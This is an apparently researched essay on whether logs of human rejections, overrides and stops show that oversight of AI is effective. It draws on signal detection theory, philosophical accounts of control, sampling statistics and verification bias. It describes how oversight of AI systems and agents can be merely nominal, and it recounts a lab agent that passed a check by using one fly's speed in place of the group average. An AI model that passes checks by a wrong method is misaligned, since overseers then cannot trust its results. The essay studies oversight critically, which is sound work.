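# Can records of human interruptions prove that oversight of AI is real?

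## What is an interruption record, and what is it supposed to show?

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong. The system may be a model that recommends whether to grant a benefit, a tool that ranks job applicants, or an AI agent that carries out a task over many steps with little direction. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, and judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. An organisation that wants to demonstrate oversight cannot directly measure harms that did not happen, but it usually has a log.

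An interruption is any act by which a person halts, rejects, overrides or takes over from an automated system. An interruption record is the log entry for that act, and it lists who acted, when, on what, and sometimes why. If the person instead lets a proposed action or decision go ahead, the entry is an approval record.

### Kinds of record

Interruptions differ in how much they stop. A rejection blocks one proposed action before it happens, as when a developer answers "No" to a coding agent that has asked to run a command. An override replaces the system's output with the person's own decision, as when a caseworker grants a claim that the model marked for refusal. A stop halts a process already running, or the whole system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the widest version in its self-assessment list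 for them, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Under this "stop-the-line" authority, an operator who suspects a systemic fault may pause everything without fear of reprisal. In a takeover, the person carries on the task by hand, as when a driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car. Flagging a case or passing it to a senior colleague is an interruption only if the system waits for the answer before acting.

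Sometimes the system itself starts the pause. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight, gives the example of a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and the income a claimant declared. The EDPS says the system should alert a caseworker and, where necessary, hand over the case. Coding agents similarly pause to ask permission. These pauses request a human decision, and the person's response produces the approval record or the interruption record. Counting the pauses themselves as human interventions credits the overseer with a precaution that the designer built in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the person who answers an agent's request is normally the user, so the person overseeing the task is also the one who wants it finished.

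### Two sample entries

The entries below are invented, but their fields are realistic. Those for the benefits office follow two sources. *Human review*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to log each override of an AI decision and the reasons for it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated checks against the EU's AI Act, checks for a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an operator identifier and risk flags. The coding agent's entry follows *Monitoring usage*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code.

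| Field | Benefits office | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| When | 14 May 2026, 10:42 | 14 May 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Who | Caseworker 0417 | The developer's account |
| What the system proposed | Refuse housing support, claim 88213 (model version 3.2, confidence 0.91) | Use of the tool "Bash", which runs shell commands |
| What happened | Override: claim granted | "reject" |
| Source of the decision | Caseworker | "user_reject" |
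| Reason | "Payslip counted twice" | No such field |

Unless an administrator switches on extra detail, the coding agent's entry omits the text of the command, so a later reader can see that the developer refused something but not what. The entry's source field indicates how the decision was made. The value "user_reject" normally means that the developer chose "No", while "user_abort" means that the developer dismissed the question without answering, which the software also treats as a rejection. A third value, "config", covers decisions that the software made without asking anyone, based on settings, rules or an earlier permission. A log with thousands of "accept" and "reject" entries may therefore contain few human decisions. Anthropic also notes that before version 2.1.216, Claude Code wrongly reported some technical failures of the permission request as "user_reject".

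The caseworker's entry is better because an auditor could pull the file and look for the payslip, but neither entry has a field for whether the person was right. The caseworker may have misread the file. The developer may have spotted a command that would delete the wrong folder, or may have thought of another way to do the job.

### What people infer from the records

Organisations that offer such records as evidence invite readers to infer that people control a system because people have stopped it. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a practitioner's guide to logging for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, contains a version of this argument based on approvals. Vaughan writes that, with the right logs, an organisation can "prove" that no shell command ran in production without a matching rule or an explicit human click. Taken literally, this claim is modest, since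 a rule is not a person and somebody can click without reading the command. Readers can easily be led to mistake the click for control, because people in the loop also have a symbolic role. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, says one of their possible roles is to signal by their presence that some regulatory work has taken place.

In March 2026, the ICO published a report on automated recruitment tools that drew on its engagement with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* recounts that employers generally considered their human involvement meaningful because they required hiring managers to review candidates' scores and manually select who went forward. The ICO looked at how managers actually handled the applications and disagreed. It frequently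 saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In the same hiring round, a manager could review one application properly and rubber-stamp the outcome of another, completing both decisions with a click.

Critics argue, conversely, that if hardly anyone ever stops the system, nobody is really checking it, but rare interruptions don't establish this. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, and they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of deference to a machine and reports the worry that HART had in effect become the decision-maker. It may have, but officers who weighed every score carefully would also have followed the tool frequently if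 its scores were mostly sound, so we can't tell them from careless officers by how often they agreed with it.

Almost no overrides may mean that the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). A high rate is no easier to interpret, since it may come from a badly calibrated system, an unsuitable use, poor training or a confusing screen. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and calls for reviewing individual cases alongside the figures. A large number of stops can also count against the system. The EDPS lists override frequency among its suggested performance indicators for oversight, but the same checklist warns that a system needing frequent intervention is deficient and should stay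 out of production until it is fixed.

Both arguments depend on whether the system's actions were good, which an ordinary log does not record.

### Four outcomes and four rates

The gap is easiest to see in a table. Here, an action or decision by the system is a defect if a competent overseer ought to stop it, and sound otherwise. The overseer either stops it or lets it through, which gives four outcomes. Each letter is the number of cases in its cell.

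| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | *a*: caught defects | *b*: missed defects |
| **Sound** | *c*: false stops | *d*: sound actions that went ahead |

Four rates follow from these cells.

| Rate | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Defect rate | Share of all the system's actions that are defects | (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) |
| Catch rate | Share of defects that the overseer stops | *a* / (*a* + *b*) |
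| False-stop rate | Share of sound actions that the overseer stops anyway | *c* / (*c* + *d*) |
| Intervention rate | Share of all actions that the overseer stops | (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) |

A log of interruptions gives *a* + *c*, the total of the left-hand column. If the organisation also keeps approval records for everything it did not stop, it knows *b* + *d* and can calculate the intervention rate. It cannot calculate the other three rates because the records do not give the four cells separately, and very different overseers can produce the same intervention rate.

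An investigator can, with some effort, split the left-hand column by asking experts which of the stops were justified. The right-hand column is harder to split because approved cases usually far outnumber stopped ones and nothing in the log marks a missed defect. Such a defect comes to light, if at all, when a claimant appeals or the software breaks. Calculating the catch rate requires *b*, and the catch rate is what most people have in mind when they hear that humans are in control.

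This way of analysing oversight comes from Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* argues that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and it applies signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for judgements made on noisy evidence. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from response bias, which is the person's readiness to report an error given the evidence they perceive. A simple score combines the two. The same analysis extends to unfair outputs, but somebody must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which row of the table a decision belongs in.

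A memory test described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why both rows matter. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says whether each is familiar. Anyone who answers "yes" every time scores 100 per cent, even a person with amnesia. Only a test that mixes in new faces can distinguish people who remember the faces from people who don't. Similarly, an overseer who stops everything has a perfect catch rate.

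The encyclopedia then compares two participants on a proper, mixed test. One recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16 per cent of the new ones. The other recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but claims to know half of the new ones. The usual measure of sensitivity, written *d*′, is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the first participant this comes to 0.99 + 0.99, and for the second to 2.05 − 0, or about 2 in each case. They are equally good at telling old from new, and the second is merely quicker to say "yes". Translated into oversight, with hits as caught defects and false alarms as false stops, the second person would catch nearly every defect and block half of the sound work too. Where defects are rare, that person would leave about three times as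 many interruption records as the first, with no better eye for a defect.

### Automation bias, process compliance and oversight capacity

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment from the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. Workplaces can strengthen this bias, because operators may fear the consequences of overruling a system that turns out to be right and, as DLA Piper observes, may need more justification to disagree than to agree. If operators have to record a reason only when they override the system, the log builds in that imbalance, which is presumably why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)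 recommends documenting a reason for agreeing as well. In the table, automation bias moves defects from *a* to *b*. The record of a defect approved this way can look the same as the record of a careful and correct approval.

Process compliance means having carried out and documented the required steps, such as a review or a signature. Oversight capacity is the knowledge, time, authority and will to notice a defect and stop it. An organisation can comply with the process without having this capacity. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine the checklist an auditor might use: the overseer has received training, the overseer knows about the tendency to trust the machine too much, and there is a stop button (the EU's AI Act requires one, or something similar, for high-risk systems). Such a list is easy to complete,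 but an overseer can satisfy every item and still miss most defects. The alternative they describe is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs. This takes far more work, and the results may not carry over from one setting to another. Interruption records fall somewhere between these two kinds of evidence. A genuine stop is better evidence than a training certificate because it shows that a person objected and acted on that occasion, but it doesn't show what the same person could have done on the occasions when no entry appeared. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that bare action logs show that an action ran, but not whether anyone had the authority and the time to prevent it.

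An organisation that shows its interruption records to a regulator, a court or the public wants them to draw a conclusion about *b*, the defects that nobody stopped, from entries about *a* and *c*. Can such records prove that oversight is real, and if not on their own, what other evidence is needed?

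## What has to be true for oversight to be real?

Suppose a reviewer at a benefits office has signed 2,000 decisions recommended by a model and changed none of them. The office has a record of who signed each decision and when. Whether anybody was overseeing the model depends on other facts about the reviewer, the software and the office, and researchers have proposed several accounts of which ones matter.

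### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most exact list of conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer can do this reliably if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button, but for software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem. "Pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, don't count. Examples are a stop button that is broken and an action that the workplace ignores by default. The benefits reviewer lacks causal power if the refusal letter goes out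 before the reviewer gets the file, or if corrections go into a queue that nobody reads.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision at hand: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what they would lead to. The overseer doesn't need to know everything, but a reviewer who sees only the model's recommendation and confidence score, without the payslips, can't discover that the model counted one payslip twice.

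An overseer has self-control if they can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through. They can lose it through severe lack of sleep or a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Someone who slams a stop button by reflex still has self-control, according to Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer may have had it at file 50 and lost it by file 1,600. A good model makes that loss more likely, since a long run without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

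Fitting intentions are the hardest of the four conditions to arrange. The overseer has to want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A reviewer may not want to if their bonus depends on closing files, or if they have to write a report after every override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, applies the four conditions to interface design and concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

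On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk, and fitting intentions also make that person effective. A reviewer without causal power, knowledge or self-control isn't morally responsible for the outcome, even if the office treats each signature as an acceptance of responsibility. People seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These perceptions don't show how much the participants could actually have done.

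The reviewer with 2,000 signatures could meet all four conditions or none of them. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough for a given job.

### Tracking and tracing

A second account came from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own.

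The first condition, tracking, requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant human moral reasons. The system includes the people as well as the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain responsiveness using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which they illustrate with a tennis match. A viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. When the live match resumes, Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

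Applied to the reviewer, the idea gives two conditionals:

- If a file were sound, the reviewer would sign it.
- If a file were defective, the reviewer would not sign it.

The word "would" is essential. The second conditional differs from the plain statement "if any of the 2,000 files was defective, the reviewer did not sign it". In standard logic, the plain statement is true whenever none of the files was defective, even if the reviewer signed them all without reading them, because there is no counterexample. Tracking requires a subjunctive conditional, which describes what would happen in circumstances that may never have arisen. Assuming that most of the files were sound, the 2,000 signatures are some evidence for the first conditional but none for the second.

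The catch rate has the same problem, because for a reviewer who never received a defective file it is 0/0, which is undefined. The counterfactual intervention rate is still defined in that case, because it measures how often the overseer would intervene if the system went wrong, whether or not it has.

Tracking also covers changes in what people want, or ought to want, from the system. In the military example, the system has to detect whether children are present at a target, and it also has to change its behaviour if the commander's relevant moral reasons change. Similarly, if parliament decides that student grants no longer count as income, a benefits office that tracks human reasons will start granting claims it used to refuse. If the model keeps refusing them and the reviewer keeps signing, the office has stopped tracking those reasons, although the log looks the same as before.

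Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to belong to designers, lawmakers or others in the chain instead of the reviewer, and they don't think anyone must approve each action just before it happens. The office could therefore satisfy the tracking condition with an idle reviewer if the model applies the benefit rules faithfully and somebody updates it when the rules change. That could be a form of human control, but the signatures would not be evidence of it.

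The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the benefits office, the vendor's engineers might know that the model misreads payslips from second jobs and expect the reviewer to catch the mistakes, while the reviewer assumes that the vendor has fixed them. An auditor would find the reviewer's name on every file but no one who satisfies the condition.

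### Virtual control

If control depends on what would happen, a person might have it without ever doing anything. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed an idea of this kind, called virtual control, to explain why social practices last. As *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks, 2021) explains it, Pettit thinks that people mostly follow custom and calculate their own advantage only when a lot is at stake. He compares self-interest to posts on either side of a rolling ball. The ball runs straight without their help, but they would keep it on course if it strayed. He also compares self-interest to a co-pilot ready to take over, and to a heating system that comes on only when a room gets too far from the set temperature.

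Applied to oversight, this means a reviewer has virtual control if they would notice a bad decision and correct it. A reviewer could have this control and still change none of 2,000 files.

Pettit's theory also distinguishes persistence from resilience. A pattern is persistent if it continues from day to day, and resilient if it can survive a disturbance. Good decisions may persist in the benefits office simply because the model is good. A reviewer on standby adds resilience, but we can't measure that resilience from a log of 2,000 decisions in which no disturbance occurred.

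Hindriks criticises the theory using one of Pettit's own examples. A golfer reconsiders her club membership when the fees rise, then remembers that the club is useful for business and stays. Pettit thinks self-interest takes control at that point, but Hindriks thinks it was in control all along, since people often compare fees before they join a club. A list of the golfer's paid subscriptions wouldn't show who is right. Similarly, the signatures at the benefits office don't show whether the reviewer is on standby, is already influencing the decisions because colleagues prepare better files when they expect a check, or is paying no attention at all.

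### What the 2026 frameworks add

Gaube and colleagues turn the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues into questions that an organisation can ask about its own arrangements. The questions about monitoring are whether the right information reaches the overseers in time, and whether they notice it and interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish two preconditions for intervention. Oversight capability covers the overseers' authority, skill, willingness, grasp of the situation and coordination with one another. Intervention feasibility covers whether the action is available, whether it addresses the risk, and how much time, effort and money it takes.

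The separation is useful because the remedies differ. If reversing a decision takes 40 minutes of paperwork and the office expects a finished file every five minutes, even an expert reviewer will sign nearly everything, and more training won't help. Simplifying the paperwork won't help a reviewer who can already reverse a decision with one click but can't read a payslip. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two formally appointed overseers. A log of such an arrangement could show two approvals on every file, which would look like double protection.

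*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July report from the research institute Data & Society, names four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In the agent systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control the system, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly counts it as an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

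One of the laboratory's tasks shows why observation has to go beyond results. The researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the error only when they went through the agent's steps. A benefits reviewer who checks only whether each decision looks reasonable would miss this kind of error as long as the wrong method kept producing acceptable answers.

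People can observe an agent's work without reading all of it, though. In another task the agent had to classify a fly's leg movements, and the lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs. The two alternate in a walking fly, so if the lines on the plot didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check is quick, but it misses some errors. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses the two can attach every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks plausible.

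Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals' ability to oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected by their decisions. She therefore objects to treating oversight as a relationship between one person and one machine. A confident risk score, for instance, may make professionals less likely to ask a colleague for advice. If she is right, the reviewer could become a worse overseer when an experienced colleague leaves, even if the reviewer's own training and software stay the same. This is compatible with the four conditions, since a colleague's advice is one source of epistemic access. But it means that some of the capacity for oversight belongs to the office, so assessing the reviewer alone could misjudge that capacity.

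### A capacity and its exercise

These accounts differ over whose abilities matter, but they all treat oversight as a capacity, something that people and their tools are able and disposed to do. A log records only the occasions when someone exercised a capacity. Someone who speaks Finnish can still speak it during a month among people who don't, but a recording of that month would contain no Finnish. An approval record is even weaker evidence, because signing a file shows only that someone could sign it.

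A stop record is better evidence, but it doesn't establish every condition. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides the high rankings of people of colour. This overseer has causal power, may have plenty of knowledge and self-control, and would leave a long list of interruptions. They also mention people who override outputs to feel needed.

The table takes each condition in turn. The traces are examples, and few logs would contain all of them.

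| Condition | Trace it may leave in a log | How the trace could exist without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An override entry | The software records the override, but the refusal letter has already gone out |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer opened the payslips and wrote a reason | The reviewer skimmed them and pasted in a stock reason |
| Self-control | Steady review times throughout the day | The reviewer left each file on the screen while thinking about something else |
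| Fitting intentions | Overrides with reasons that cite the claimant's circumstances | The reviewer wrote respectable reasons for prejudiced decisions |
| Tracking | Decisions changed after the law changed | An unrelated software update happened to change them |
| Tracing | A named person signed for the system | That person doesn't understand the model, or thinks that the vendor answers for it |
| Virtual control | A long run of approvals with no reported harm | The model made no serious mistakes, or nobody reported them |
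| Oversight capability | Training certificates and permission to override | The reviewer is afraid to use the permission |
| Intervention feasibility | Quick overrides in the past | They date from a time when the office had fewer files |
| Knowledge of the system | A completed course on the model's limits | The vendor has since replaced the model |
| Observation | The reviewer opened a full record of the system's steps | The record was too long to make sense of |
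| Control over how the system works | Settings that restrict its tools and data | They are factory defaults that don't fit the task |
| Timely intervention | A stop entry with a time | The harm came first |

### Can anyone know about a capacity that nobody has used?

A sceptic could reply that all this makes oversight impossible to check. If the reviewer never had reason to stop a file, the office can claim that the reviewer would have stopped one if necessary, a critic can deny it, and neither can point to anything that happened. Regulators might then do better to rely on logs, which at least record what people did.

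An unused capacity can still be tested, though the sceptic is right that such assertions are easy to make. Many household circuit breakers have a test button that imitates a fault, so the owner needn't wait for a real one. Similarly, a manager can run a seeded test by slipping a file with a known defect into the reviewer's normal work. The manager then learns something about the reviewer as they actually are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the corresponding point about Fischer and Ravizza's theory, in which imagined alternatives serve only to reveal a disposition that the actual decision-making process already has.

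Simpler tests can check one condition at a time. The office can test causal power by entering an override and checking that the letter isn't sent. It can test epistemic access by asking the reviewer to explain a file. The seeded file also tests whether the reviewer is paying attention and is willing to object during routine work, as long as the reviewer doesn't know it is there.

A good test result can still mislead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was responding to snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A reviewer who catches ten planted errors may likewise have noticed that the planted files have unusual reference numbers. Tracking requires the right response across widely varied circumstances, so the tests have to vary the kind of defect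 and its setting, and somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough. A pass in November is also only indirect evidence about the files signed in March, when the workload, the model or the reviewer's state of mind may have been different.

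## Why can the same stop count come from a careful overseer or an absent one?

The number of stops in a log depends on how well the overseer watches and also on how often the system goes wrong. One equation relates the four rates:

intervention rate = defect rate × catch rate + (1 − defect rate) × false-stop rate

The first product is the share of all actions that were caught defects, and the second is the share that were false stops. An organisation with complete records knows the intervention rate on the left, but it can't work out the three unknowns on the right from one equation. Suppose the intervention rate is 0.5 per cent. If one action in 200 is a defect, that rate could come from an overseer who catches every defect and stops nothing else. It could also come from somebody who stops every 200th action without looking at any of them.

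### Ten thousand actions, fifty stops

Suppose a log covers 10,000 actions, of which the overseer stopped 50. Experts go through the 50 and conclude that 27 were defects and 23 were sound. This grading is worth doing, because it practically rules out the person who stops actions at random, unless about half of everything the system does is a defect. It still leaves room for both of these cases:

| | Case A | Case B |
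|---|---|---|
| Defects among the 10,000 actions | 30 | 300 |
| Defects stopped | 27 | 27 |
| Defects missed | 3 | 273 |
| Sound actions stopped | 23 | 23 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 9% |
| False-stop rate | 0.23% | 0.24% |
| Intervention rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the equation, case A is 0.003 × 0.9 + 0.997 × 0.0023, and case B is 0.03 × 0.09 + 0.97 × 0.0024. Both come to about 0.005. The overseer in case B could arrive at the 0.09 by examining one action in ten, catching 90 per cent of the defects among those, and approving everything else unexamined. That overseer is absent for nine-tenths of the job but leaves the same graded log as the careful overseer in case A.

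Grading the stops adds a second equation: the defect rate times the catch rate must equal 27 in 10,000. Any pair of rates with that product fits the log. If the 27 were the only defects, the catch rate was 100 per cent. If all 9,950 approved actions were defects too, it was 0.27 per cent. Nobody would believe the second extreme, but ruling it out requires information from outside the log.

A good outside estimate of the defect rate would show whether the overseer was careful or absent. If independent testing had found about 30 errors per 10,000 actions, 27 correct stops in that many actions would mean a catch rate of about 90 per cent. But the estimate has to come from the same kind of work. A defect rate measured on tidy test files will be too low for an office whose claimants send in blurred photographs of payslips, which will make the overseer look better than they are.

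### Checking what the overseer let through

The organisation can also have experts examine a random sample of the approved actions, say 200 of the 9,950. In case A, where the approved actions include three missed defects, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about (1 − 200/9,950)³, or 94 per cent. In case B, where they include 273, the chance is about (1 − 273/9,950)²⁰⁰, or 0.4 per cent, and the experts should expect to find five or six defects.

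One defect wouldn't be conclusive, because there is a 6 per cent chance of finding one even if the overseer is careful. Two or more would be hard to attribute to chance, since they would turn up in about 97 per cent of samples in case B and about 0.1 per cent in case A.

A clean sample is much less informative than it looks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses this mistake among surgeons who read too much into a series of operations with no deaths or complications. It restates a formula now known as the rule of three. If an event hasn't occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can therefore claim only that the complication rate is probably below 3 per cent.

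The rule follows from a calculation. If each case has probability *p* of going wrong, the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that would still produce a clean run at least one time in 20. For small *p*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 200 clean checks, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. At that rate, the 9,950 approved actions could include about 149 missed defects, so the overseer's catch rate could be as low as 15 per cent.

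Suppose the organisation wants to show that the catch rate is at least 80 per cent. With 27 defects caught, there can be at most six misses. By the rule of three, ruling out seven takes about 4,260 clean checks, since 3/4,260 is about 7/9,950. The number needed is somewhat lower because the experts draw from a finite pile and never check the same action twice. Solving (1 − *n*/9,950)⁷ = 0.05 gives about 3,500 checks, more than a third of the pile, all of which must be clean.

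Even the overseer in case A would probably not produce a clean sample of 3,500, because with three real misses in the pile, a sample that size has only about a 28 per cent chance of containing none of them. If the experts find one defect, they need about 5,200 checks in all, with no second defect, to reach the same conclusion. In case B, about 110 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one defect. At ten minutes a check, 200 checks would occupy one expert for about 33 hours and 3,500 would take more than 580. Exposing poor oversight takes far fewer checks than confirming good oversight because a poor overseer leaves many more misses to find.

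The rule of three ignores anything the organisation knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this is a mistake when an event has never occurred in the data, and that analysts should state what they already know as a probability distribution and update it with the data. A cautious upper limit can lead to a worse decision if someone later treats it as a best estimate. An office with a thorough audit from last year could reasonably run fewer checks this year. But the office has an interest in the answer, so a regulator would want to see where the starting assumption came from.

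The calculations also assume that an expert who examines a defect will recognise it. An approval that nobody complained about may still have let a defect through, so 200 such approvals can't be counted as 200 clean checks.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. Doctors usually give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, only to patients who screen positive, so they learn little about the patients the screening missed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this problem, called verification bias, in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the bias with an invented cancer screening programme.

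The programme scans 500 patients, and 100 scans look abnormal. Of those 100 patients, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. A researcher who counts only the biopsies will conclude that the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 per cent. (Sensitivity here is the medical equivalent of the catch rate.)

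The correction scales each group up to its full size. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cases among all 100. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had it, which suggests 50 cases among all 400. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 per cent.

An organisation that has its stops graded and a sample of its approvals checked can use the same arithmetic, but the result is very sensitive to the number of misses in the sample. In the cancer example, the corrected sensitivity is 77 per cent if the 40 biopsies find two missed cancers, 87 per cent if they find one, and 100 per cent if they find none. The estimate varies even more in Case A, where the catch rate comes out at 100 per cent if the sample of 200 approvals contains no defects and 35 per cent if it contains one, because that one defect represents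 about 50 among all the approvals. No sample of 200 can produce the true figure of 90 per cent.

Cronin and Vickers found this instability in published research. A 2004 study of a test for cervical cancer, with 435 participants, reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent. One missed case would have lowered that to 70 per cent. In a heart study with 32 missed cases, adding or removing seven or eight would have moved the estimate of 65 per cent by only about three points. The heart study was also far larger, but in simulations Cronin and Vickers found that the number of missed cases mattered more than the share of patients with a definitive result.

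Verification bias can also arise when everyone is checked but in different ways. *Verification bias*, in the Catalog of Bias, describes a study of a blood test for clots in the lung. Patients with a positive result had a lung scan, while those with a negative result had only routine follow-up, which could miss a clot that dissolved without causing symptoms. An organisation does something similar if experts review every stop but approvals get a second look only when somebody appeals. The error can be large. In a meta-analysis of a stool test for bowel cancer, the pooled sensitivity was 0.70 in studies with verification bias and 0.36 in studies without it.

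### Selective labels

Verification bias concerns the actions the overseer let through, but a related problem makes the figure of 27 correct stops less certain than it seemed. A blocked action never ran, so nobody can observe what it would have done.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and used bail as its example. The court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the judge's decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

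D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a company that made very small loans and wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. The company could check whether borrowers repaid when the officers had lent and the AI would have refused, but not when the officers had refused and the AI would have lent, because no loan was made. If the AI recommends loans and officers have the last word, those unknown cases are the officers' overrides. D'Amour, explaining a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that the uncertainty about how the officers compare with the AI is proportional to the number of such cases, so the more of these overrides there are, the less an evaluator knows about whether the officers improve on the AI.

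Researchers have partial remedies. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. If a manager assigns files at random, the outcomes of actions that a lenient reviewer allows give some idea of what would have happened if the actions a stricter colleague stopped had gone ahead. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this fails for actions that every reviewer stops, because nobody ever sees their outcomes. It is also hard to adjust for what a reviewer knew but didn't record, such as something learned in a phone call with the claimant. For that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers and needs further assumptions to get a single one.

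Investigating only the approvals that look suspicious can be a poor substitute for random sampling, because the results may not hold for the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using data from patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive heart test. They scored how well the models ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. However, the researchers had to use a different outcome for the untested patients, serious cardiac events within 30 days.

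Schubert and colleagues explain the reversal by how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go together with disease, and a model can learn to treat it as a warning sign, which it isn't among untested patients. Likewise, tidy-looking files that a manager reopened because of a tip-off would be a poor guide to other tidy-looking files.

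### When the overseen party adapts

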